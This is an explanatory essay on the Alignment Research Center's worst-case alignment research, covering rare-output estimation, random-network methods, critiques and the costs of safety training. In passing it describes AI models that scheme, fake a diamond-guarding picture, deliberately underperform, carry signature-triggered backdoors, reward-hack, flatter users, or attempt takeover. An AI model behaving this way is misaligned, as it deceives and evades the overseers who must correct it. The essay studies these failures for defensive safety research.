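ARC's first published test on language models used a much simpler kind of failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating how often a small transformer would choose a particular word fragment as its next output. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. They then picked up to 256 outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs,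 and gave each method only about 65,000 model runs to estimate their probabilities.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, sampled mostly from those, and corrected for the skewed sampling. The method inspired by ARC's ideas, quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the model's final internal state on 65,000 ordinary inputs and split each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treated the parts as independent, combined every first part with every second part, and counted how many of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations would produce the rare output.

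Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. A score of 1.48 is what a method would get if it were always too low by a factor of 3.8 or always too high by a factor of 11.

| Average score (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all outputs (equivalent to ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
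| Fitting a bell curve to the model's scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, one position at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ARC's method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than both kinds of importance sampling. Its lead over ordinary sampling shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. Extra samples didn't close the gap, because the two parts of the internal state weren't independent. David Matolcsi, a theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, considers the experiment a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one.

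Wu and Hilton had reason to continue anyway, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Training against its estimates is therefore essentially adversarial training, which can't help when those inputs are too hard to find. For instance, suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but we can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the bits as random.

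*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero, which could hide a real danger. Splitting the internal state mainly overestimates the probability of rare events, which would lead developers to spend money on false alarms. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and the extreme values common in language models' internal states can still distort the result.

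### Random networks

ARC then moved to a setting where it could prove theorems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training. The algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates the network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

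A single unit's average output, for example, can be calculated without running the network. The units in the experiments pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 21,000 samples for a typical error of 1%.

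In a whole network, the numbers entering later units only roughly follow a bell curve, so the algorithm tracks statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones describe how much each unit varies and how pairs of units vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, uses the weights to calculate those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$ (the number of units per layer) gives a squared error proportional to $1/n^K$ when $n$ is large.

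For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \quad\text{compared with}\quad O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{for sampling},$$

as long as the required error is small enough. (The proof covers networks whose units compute polynomials, but the experiments gave similar results with more common kinds of unit.) At width 256, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

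The rare-event results are the most encouraging for ARC's purpose. The researchers changed the last stage of a four-layer network so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs to do as well. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of around two in a hundred million.

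These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current software spends most of its running time on steps that involve few of those operations, so it doesn't yet save as much time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

Depth is a more serious problem. They conjecture that the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. With $K=3$, doubling the depth would multiply this limit by eight unless the width $n$ doubled too. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd started a public contest to find better algorithms. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows" but is confident that people can improve them significantly.

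The warm-up round used networks 256 units wide with eight hidden layers, and the next phase increased the depth to 32. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase, which had a deadline of 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. If the conjecture is right, these networks are easier for ARC's approach than the earlier ones, since their ratio of depth to width is 1/64, compared with 1/8 in the second phase. In both later phases, entrants could use about as much computation as 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

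The leading entries in the warm-up round mostly combined the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) third-order cumulant method with small trained networks that took the cumulants as inputs. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and AIcrowd lists $80,000 in final-phase prizes for the best scores. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside another $20,000 for the idea that most improves ARC's understanding, with a preference for mechanistic methods over heavy sampling or careful tuning. ARC needs both kinds of prize because an algorithm tuned to random networks could get the best score without helping with trained networks.

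### Trained networks

ARC's results are much more limited for trained networks, which are the only ones that could threaten anyone. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that their estimates became less reliable as the network moved away from its random starting point.

Training can put important information in the cumulants that the algorithm leaves out. ARC ran into this problem in a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last set of weights was trained. It found a way to include the missing information in the explanation, but in 2025 it was still looking for an efficient way to use that information.

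In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC concedes that it can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. It wants an exhaustive account of everything a model has learned, so a rough description of the model's strategy doesn't count. ARC has published a collection of small trained models called AlgZoo, including one with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, and says that explaining these models would be "a huge milestone".

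ARC argues for starting with random networks because trained ones contain the same mess with more structure on top. Interpretability researchers often trace a behaviour part of the way and then reach a mess they can't explain, which may or may not contain the important part. If ARC could already handle the mess, it could follow each new piece of structure as training added it. One commenter on the contest doubted that methods for random networks would carry over to trained ones, because the errors in a trained network probably won't resemble random noise. Nobody has yet extended a method that works on random networks through a whole training run, so the evidence doesn't favour either side.

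If ARC succeeded, an explanation of a chess program would let the estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position with less compute than playing out the games. The estimator would predict a lower chance of winning in games where the program wasn't trying, because the effort is part of why the program wins, but it wouldn't explicitly report the lack of effort. Developers could also estimate the probability that investigating a particular incident would reveal something horribly wrong, and that probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This wouldn't catch a takeover so complete that an investigation would find nothing.

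### Why watch the training?

Developers could avoid much of the tax if they could analyse a finished model only when they had a reason to worry. ARC thinks, based on cryptography, that this can't work in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe in the possibility of indistinguishability obfuscation, which means scrambling any program so that it behaves as before, but nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A neural network is a program, so if someone scrambled its weights this way, studying them would be hopeless.

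The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. The history of training might be easier to describe than the result. For example, AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has an enormous number of weights, but the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce them and trace where each one came from.

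Watching training might also keep a model from having information that its overseer lacks. In its work on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC worried that gradient descent might discover facts using less computation than any process that explains them to people. Under the new plan, each fact the model learns also goes into the explanation, so the estimator could take it into account when calculating the chance of catastrophe, even if no person understood it.

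Obfuscated networks are possible, but gradient descent may not produce them. A network that nobody has deliberately scrambled might be fairly easy to analyse after training, and a developer willing to assume this could save money. ARC doesn't assume it because it wants a method that works whatever networks turn out to be like. The method therefore has to be part of the training run from the start, so a regulator who received only the finished weights couldn't use it.

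ARC doesn't yet know what form the record of structure should take. Its best guess involves compression, on the theory that anything unusual about a network makes a shorter description of it possible. The researcher who set out the plan says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Matolcsi's objections

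After leaving ARC, Matolcsi wrote that he was very sceptical of its full plan, although he thought the work might produce a useful empirical technique. Three of his objections concern what an explanation is supposed to explain.

Some facts that a network has learned can't be explained from its internals. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the reasons for that lie in American history. Anyone explaining the model has to assume such facts. But an explanation that also assumes the model behaves nicely when asked is useless for alignment, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the facts that can be assumed from those that must be explained.

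Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, at first hoped that methods for explaining networks would be valuable even without an answer. After discussing it with others, he agreed that any realistic use of these methods would have to deal with such facts, because developers train real models on real data. He still thought the problem would be easier to solve once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

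Christiano replied after returning in 2026. In a purely computational setting, such as chess, he now expects an explanation to cover everything, including how much a program's chances of winning fall if it loses its queen. For facts about the outside world, ARC would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. A search for simple facts could choose "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of the network, but wouldn't choose "This model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model. This answer is reasonable in principle, but ARC hasn't tested it and won't be able to until it can explain networks in computational settings.

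Matolcsi also worried that the explaining algorithm might run out of compute before it reached any deceptive planning in the model. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. Deriving both facts from gravity would give a better explanation, so an algorithm that looked for such improvements might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics.

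Mark Xu of ARC answered that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent determines which facts a model memorizes and which it derives from a general rule just by reducing the training error, and Xu hoped that a suitable score for explanations would have the same effect. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training succeeds by favouring simple solutions that perform well, and this doesn't get rid of scheming. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming reliably even when the scheming didn't affect the model's performance, while ignoring countless other things that didn't affect it either.

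ARC has since changed its plan, which avoids part of this dispute. Christiano says ARC no longer chooses which behaviours to explain, and instead looks for a single explanation, about as large as the model, that helps answer typical questions about it. Very specific questions require some extra information. The estimator handles the remaining unstructured detail by using more computing time. ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to learn, and Christiano proposes learning everything needed to predict the model's training error. The new plan is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized and more ambitious, since it has to explain all the structure a model has learned.

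The remaining objection is about systems outside the model. If an AI does well because it uses a Python interpreter, searches the internet or hires people, its success depends on how they behave. People usually explain such things by goals, for example that there is food in the shop because competent employees want to stock the shelves. But if we also accept the explanation that the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI wants them to, we can't tell whether the AI is guarding the diamond or faking the picture.

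Christiano proposes representing the outside world with learned models that predict its behavior. He concedes that this gives no guarantee about any further AI that the first AI builds. ARC would offer the first AI the same alignment methods it offers people, but the AI might still not use them successfully.

### Which inputs does the estimate cover?

A critic pointed out in August 2026 that ARC's results no longer included the distribution $D$, which developers in the original scheme keep adjusting to find situations in which the model fails. The formal principle and the theorems about random networks instead use input distributions that are fixed before the estimator starts. The inputs are uniformly random in the principle and follow a bell curve in the theorems.

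An attacker could exploit this if they know something about deployment that the developers don't. Suppose a company's test equipment reports temperatures to three significant figures, but its customers' equipment reports four. A model that misbehaves only on readings with a fourth figure could have a failure rate of zero on the test distribution. Even a perfect estimator would then report zero, although the model would fail as soon as customers used it.

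ARC notes that a second network could turn random numbers into realistic inputs, so an estimate over random numbers can cover realistic situations too. The critic replied that the second network has the same problem, because it might never generate a fourth figure. Wu and Hilton suggested making the distribution wide enough to give every possible situation at least a tiny probability. But widening the distribution makes each situation rarer. If one in $10^{20}$ inputs has a fourth figure and the model fails on all of them, the estimator has to distinguish a failure probability of $10^{-20}$ from zero. Hilton has listed small estimates getting "lost in the noise" among the objections that worry him most.

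The objection describes the results so far accurately, but it doesn't show that the approach must fail. The critic also thought that a correct explanation could reveal a dangerous mechanism without anyone having to trigger it, which ordinary training can't do. ARC has begun to consider unknown distributions. It is willing to learn about the world from samples because nobody has optimized the world to fool developers, whereas training might have optimized the model to do so. It has spent very little time on the details.

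### The odds in August 2026

Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists usually assume when they see a surprising result. He thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, and he gives this less than even odds. If the first bet is right, a reliable estimate is possible, but whether developers could compute it in practice depends on the second.

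*Returning to ARC* gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about their behaviour that sampling can't answer. It estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

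He thinks this is an exceptional opportunity compared with other safety projects, partly because if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months. ARC is also prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

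## Did the two demands together make the problem unsolvable?

We can't tell from ARC's low odds whether Christiano's standard is impossible to meet. Perhaps no alignment method could be both worst-case robust and competitive. Perhaps one exists, but nobody could ever show that it meets the standard. Or perhaps researchers could find a method and show that it works, but not before someone builds AI that needs it. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. Even if one of them is true, the search could have been worthwhile.

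### Why Christiano thought it was worth trying

In 2017 Christiano acknowledged that people might reject his requirements as too demanding, but he gave two reasons for pursuing them anyway. First, it is very hard to say in advance what is impossible, and he saw no fundamental obstruction. Even if the full standard was out of reach, it might be "almost possible", and researchers would have to weaken it only slightly. Second, if there was an obstruction, he wanted to understand it in detail, because that would help researchers choose what to work on and help everyone else build institutions to cope with AI that nobody could fully align.

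In *My research methodology* (2021), he gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. He said the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

One of these intuitions was that people working on theory problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve them or get a clear picture of why they can't. He saw worst-case alignment as more like a theory problem than practical alignment, which he considered a messy engineering problem. Even on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, researchers have obtained "consolation prizes" in the form of results about why it is hard to settle. If worst-case alignment turned out to be impossible, he thought there was a good chance of finding a simple hard case and explaining what causes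 the misalignment there.

He also drew on his own experience with the problem, which had seemed fairly hopeless to him ten years earlier. Since then he had come to believe that people could use AI assistants to judge work beyond their own ability, and he saw imitative generalization as a plausible way around the main remaining weakness. He was also encouraged that modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, since alignment might turn out the same way.

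These are reasonable grounds for starting a research project, but they are weak evidence that a solution exists. The same essay includes a failure story for the simplest version of imitative generalization. Christiano himself pointed out that the comparison with theory problems is imperfect, because theory problems usually have a precise statement and nobody has precisely defined a "plausible story". He suspected that precision wasn't essential, but he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the whole approach.

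### Why the 2026 figure is lower

The 2021 figure of 25–50% and the 2026 figure of about 10% measure different things, so the fall doesn't necessarily show growing pessimism. The 2021 figure covers any strategy that researchers might find, has no deadline, and counts a proposal as a success if it works on paper. The 2026 figure covers only ARC's programme, which has to produce working methods before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

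Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that a solution can be found eventually, a 50% chance that it would come from ARC's kind of approach, and a 50% chance that ARC would finish in time. ARC's chance of success is then

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.1.$$

Someone whose view of feasibility hadn't changed at all since 2021 could therefore give both estimates.

The deadline may be close. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates that full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years. In *Paul Christiano*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In that case, even a perfect method would come too late if it took five years to develop, however little it cost to run.

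According to Patel, Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. His August estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman may sound more optimistic, but it covers all existing methods together and describes AI that may be much less capable than superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves while AI research is accelerating. If they do, the problem was solvable, even if people working alone would have run out of time.

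### A search that never ends

A commenter on the 2017 essay worried that researchers could spend years trying to make AI robust in the worst case without succeeding or learning why they had failed. The systems that companies train might turn out robust enough never to fail catastrophically, in which case most of the research would have been useless. The commenter doubted that conceptual work could give firm answers about something as complicated as the real world, but held this view tentatively because such work had occasionally been very important.

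The first half of this prediction has held up well. Almost ten years later, researchers have neither found a method that meets the standard nor proved that none exists.

Whether AI is robust enough in practice is harder to judge. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC* says that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. They may partly be judging different things, since a model can have decent values overall and still cheat at its tasks. The break-ins of 2026 were serious but not catastrophic. Christiano doesn't think any existing system can overpower its overseers, so we can't tell from any of this how a model would behave if it could.

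Even if the commenter is right about practical robustness, the search could still have been good insurance against existing methods failing. The objection is stronger against asking the whole field to work to this standard, which Christiano doesn't recommend.

### Messy costs

Another early critic thought that some of the AIs people could build are almost certainly both aligned and competitive. The critic doubted that researchers would find a fundamental reason why alignment is impossible, and thought any impossibility result would cover only a tiny part of the range of possible designs. The critic instead expected aligned AIs to take more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many "messy" reasons. For example, human values are complicated, so an AI that serves them would be harder to design, maintain and secure than one with a simple goal. Developers would also risk losing its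 alignment every time they improved it.

In the discussion that followed, another participant suggested an AI that would keep a group of people in a secure box, acquire resources, and eventually give those people control of them. It wouldn't need to understand human values in detail, only what it means to keep people secure and give them meaningful control. Nobody liked this plan, in which only the people in the box survive, but it was a way to ask how much less efficient an aligned AI would have to be. The critic answered that even this AI would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to protect people, who can't copy themselves, move to safer hardware or redesign themselves to resist attack as software can.

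They were arguing about whether a competitive aligned system could exist, while Christiano's standard applies to methods for producing one. Some set of network weights might perform as well as any unaligned system and never try to hurt anyone, but this would be little help if training found those weights only by luck and nobody could recognize them.

Later measurements give the critic's prediction some support. Debate training slowed learning, and Redwood's injury filter rejected more than half of what its model wrote. But Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers to roughly 1% in about a year, so some messy overheads fall quickly once engineers work on them.

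### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote out his objections to iterated amplification, and Christiano replied in detail. Yudkowsky's main point was that a system made of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating symbols and thereby holds a conversation in Chinese. The person doesn't understand the conversation, so their tastes and values have no effect on it. In the same way, a huge team of well-meaning assistants might carry out a plan that none of them understands.

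As a test, Yudkowsky imagined assistants who each work for one day and can learn nothing more advanced than algebra. He asked how a team of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He couldn't see how they would do it except by running a larger program without understanding it, in which case they couldn't make the result reflect their good intentions.

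Christiano agreed that amplification would fail if the team ran a misaligned optimizer without understanding it. But he argued that misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, so combining aligned parts doesn't automatically produce it. He wanted to start with weak agents that lacked those pressures and combine them in ways that didn't add any. The two men disagreed about whether people could divide up difficult thinking in this way, and Christiano hoped to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

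Yudkowsky also argued that an AI would have to be extremely capable to imitate a person accurately, so developers would need to trust a dangerous system before they could build a safe one. As he understood one of Christiano's earlier ideas, developers would train a million varied predictors in the hope that at least one was honest, then check them against reality wherever they disagreed. This would make the system about a million times more expensive.

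Yudkowsky said he could accept a slowdown of around 20 times. Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". He had already become pessimistic about the million predictors. Allowing a larger slowdown might not have saved the idea, since Yudkowsky couldn't see how to make it work at all with imperfect imitations.

### Soares's sharp left turn

In July 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that most alignment proposals ignored the hardest part of the problem. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize far beyond its training but its alignment doesn't. He presented his criticisms as conversations with imaginary supporters of each proposal, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals.

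One conversation was about eliciting latent knowledge, in which developers train a reporter to reveal what an AI knows. Soares worried that the AI's new capabilities might not come from gradient descent, just as people's technological knowledge grew through culture rather than genetic evolution. Developers might then be unable to correct the AI quickly by training it on its bad behaviour. He also worried that the AI might develop new concepts that the reporter couldn't read. He compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution and learning to decode what they see, and then one species starting to do abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up would need to be very capable, and developers would have to find a way to keep it honest.

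Christiano found the argument too vague to test. He said ARC already considers specific ways an AI's capabilities might outgrow its training. The AI might learn a model of cause and effect that works in new situations, reason in longer chains of logic, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. Some of these created real problems for ARC, but none looked fatal. He wanted a description of a computation an AI might perform that would defeat the reporter.

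One commenter replied that finding a precise description might be the hard part, and that researchers who study only the failures they can describe will miss the others. Christiano compared this to telling cryptographers not to fix a known attack because the real danger is unknown attacks.

Christiano's test is limited because a method could pass it and still fail in the way Soares expects. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could show a method to be safe, but only weak evidence that no safe method exists. Until someone makes Soares's objection more specific, researchers can't use it to judge which methods handle a sharp left turn better than others.

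### What could anyone prove?

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, results on undetectable backdoors rule out any practical inspection method that would find every backdoor in every finished network, whoever built it. A malicious developer could make a network misbehave only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Testers without the key couldn't find such an input, and the developer might be able to scramble the network so that its weights didn't reveal the signature check either. But these results don't show that ordinary training produces such networks, or that developers couldn't disable a backdoor without finding it. They also don't cover overseers who watch a network throughout training, as ARC plans to do.

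ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* asks a more basic question, which is whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation that a computer can check. It considers circuits that turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ other bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. Suppose that one of these circuits never turns an input ending in $n$ zeros into an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind, and if the outputs were random, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of ending in $n$ zeros. The chance that none of them does is roughly

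$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, this is about $10^{-445}$. A circuit with this property almost certainly has it for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones.

ARC conjectures that some fast checking algorithm accepts a short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists expect to be false.

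If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks can be explained in its sense, and change direction. Christiano hoped for informative failures of this kind, though this one would apply only to methods that depend on such explanations. If the conjecture is true, ARC thinks nobody will be able to prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Researchers might still find a checking algorithm that seems to work.

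Researchers may therefore never get a proof that ARC's approach is sound, even if it is, though Christiano's standard doesn't require one.

### Relaxing one demand at a time

We can get some idea of which demand caused the trouble by relaxing each one and seeing whether the rejected methods recover.

If cost didn't matter, developers could just build a spreadsheet instead of an AI, so a more useful test is to give them a somewhat larger budget. Amplification would still have no way to pass on a body of knowledge too large for an assistant to memorize, and imitative generalization would still provide no incentive to find facts that don't improve its predictions. Some counterexamples in the work on eliciting latent knowledge depend on the budget, but nobody knows how much larger it would have to be to overcome them.

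Soares thought nobody knew how to build an AI that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamonds and keep that goal after a sharp left turn. He considered this task easier than making an AI honest, because "diamond" is a simple physical concept and "truth" isn't. If he was right, even an unlimited budget wouldn't have let developers give a very capable AI a goal of their choice.

Relaxing the demand for worst-case reliability helps much more. Lightweight classifiers and training on human feedback or ethical advice all become acceptable, and all improve behaviour in practice. But developers would have to accept that they can't put an upper limit on how often rare failures happen.

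So these methods failed mainly because they weren't reliable in the worst case. Competitiveness contributed more indirectly, by ruling out ways to make the worst case easier to handle, such as using AI only for narrow tasks or ignoring any knowledge that people can't check.

Researchers could also relax only part of the worst-case demand. They could require a finished network to be safe on every input, but consider only the kinds of network that training tends to produce. This would still cover attackers, and Shlegeris's distinction gives less reason to assume the worst about training. But researchers would then need to know which kinds of network those are.

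### From a vanishing overhead to a doubling

The limit on cost became looser over time.

| Year | Acceptable cost | Would a method that always doubles the cost pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Overhead falls towards zero as a share of the total | No |
| 2018 | Christiano considers a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless | Unclear |
| 2021 | Overhead is bounded, and experiments must show whether training costs 1.01 or 101 times as much | Depends on what developers will accept |
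| 2025 | ARC accepts an explanation that takes as long to find as the model takes to train | Yes |
| 2026 | ARC aims for a "manageable" tax and will give up methods that scale worse than training | Probably |

The change wasn't steady. In its December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still asked for training that used about as much computation as training the unaligned system. It also wasn't simply a change in Christiano's opinion. Before he returned, ARC had already published the post that called a 100% tax a small price, and the 2026 goal of a manageable tax comes from another ARC researcher's account of the plan.

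If $A(C)$ is the extra cost of aligning a system that would otherwise cost $C$, the change is roughly from

$$\frac{A(C)}{C} \to 0 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{A(C)}{C} \le k,$$

where $k$ is a constant. The new condition allows the flat 1% overhead that the old one ruled out. But it also allows 1,000% if $k$ is large enough, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. It still rules out costs that grow faster than the system does. If $A(C) = C^{1.1}$, for example, the overhead is 10 times the original cost when $C = 10^{10}$ and about 32 times when $C = 10^{15}$.

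The looser condition doesn't make the methods Christiano had rejected workable. The doubled computation in the amplification experiments might now be acceptable, but amplification could still fail in the same main way. The looser condition helps ARC's current plan much more.

There is a good argument for loosening the limit at this stage. A strict limit helps researchers discard bad ideas early, but once they have a specific plan, they can ask how much overhead it would add and whether anyone would accept that. However, loosening the limit also brings back the temptation to underestimate the overhead, which Christiano warned about in 2017. ARC's willingness to abandon methods that scale badly offers some protection, but it doesn't limit constant-factor overhead.

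### Did researchers get a clear hard case?

Christiano hoped to find a simple but hard case, and the best candidate is the SmartVault, where an AI may report what people would believe instead of what it knows. None of the proposals in ARC's contest solved it.

But ARC defeated those proposals with separate counterexamples, and never gave a general reason why every method must fail. Researchers therefore have a clear example of the difficulty, but they don't know whether it can be overcome.

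Work on debate came closer to what he had hoped for. Obfuscated arguments began as a practical problem in experiments with people. Researchers later proved a lower limit on how many human judgements a broad class of debate protocols needs. The proof establishes what is impossible and under which assumptions, but only for one family of methods.

These results are reasonable progress for a fairly small group, even without a complete solution. Yudkowsky, who thought amplification was fundamentally the wrong way to get a powerful aligned AI, still recommended in 2018 that funders give Christiano as much money as he could use. He thought that having an idea that addressed any of the real difficulties was a large and unusual achievement.

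Christiano has since changed his mind about how much of the field's effort should go into new methods. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he looks back at his 2016 essay about aligning AI built with existing techniques. He is mostly proud of it and thinks its description of future AI fits 2026 well, but he says it focused too much on developing new methods compared with building scientific understanding. He attributes this largely to the essay's scope, but also thinks he underrated scientific understanding at the time.

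In 2021 he had already given perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm, he expected the practical work to take orders of magnitude more investment than the theory.

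## How do AI companies trade reliability against cost?

AI companies release models without waiting for a method that meets Christiano's standard. They have to decide how much capability, money and time to give up for better behaviour, and what evidence of good behaviour is enough. Some of these trades are visible in test scores, and others in decisions about research and schedules.

### What safety training costs a model

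In 2022, InstructGPT's scores at first fell on tests including reading comprehension and translation from French, and OpenAI recovered most but not all of the loss. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that small models lost ability on a wide range of tests after training on human preferences. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. If that pattern had held for every later kind of model, the loss of ability from ordinary safety training would have stopped mattering.

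Safety training has hurt performance more in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues (2025) trained such models to refuse harmful requests, and the models became safer but worse at reasoning. Training on example answers that refused almost at once made the models safest but lowered their accuracy the most. Examples that first reasoned about the request lowered accuracy less but left more harmful answers. The safety training came at the very end, so a company that mixes it with other training might lose less accuracy. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies rarely publish scores for the same model without its safety training.

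These studies report both costs and benefits as averages over test questions. Developers can use these averages to estimate what typical good behaviour costs and decide whether to adopt a method, but can learn very little from them about rare failures.

### Ten failures and a capability check

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents could find cheap fixes for alignment failures on their own (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They gave teams of five agents one failure at a time, such as deception, reward hacking or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), to fix in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, saw its score and tried again, for up to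 48 hours.

For each test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If the original model scored $s_b^0$, the trained one scored $s_b$ and a perfect score is 1, that share is

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of $c_b$ over three to five tests of the same failure. A method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't get a high score by fixing only the easy cases.

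The best methods' share of the possible improvement ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't generalize. Anthropic had found much the same when it trained Claude on scenarios that closely resembled its blackmail test.

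Chen and colleagues also required the fixes to be competitive. They disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. "Clearly" meant that the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 test prompts, the score must fall by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to disqualify a method.

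Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check only rules out a collapse, and smaller losses passed it. Instruction-following fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the fix for reward hacking also lowered mathematics scores by 10 points. Any one drop in instruction-following could be noise, but the overall decline is probably real. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times, though the true figure is somewhat higher because several of the ten cases started from the same model.

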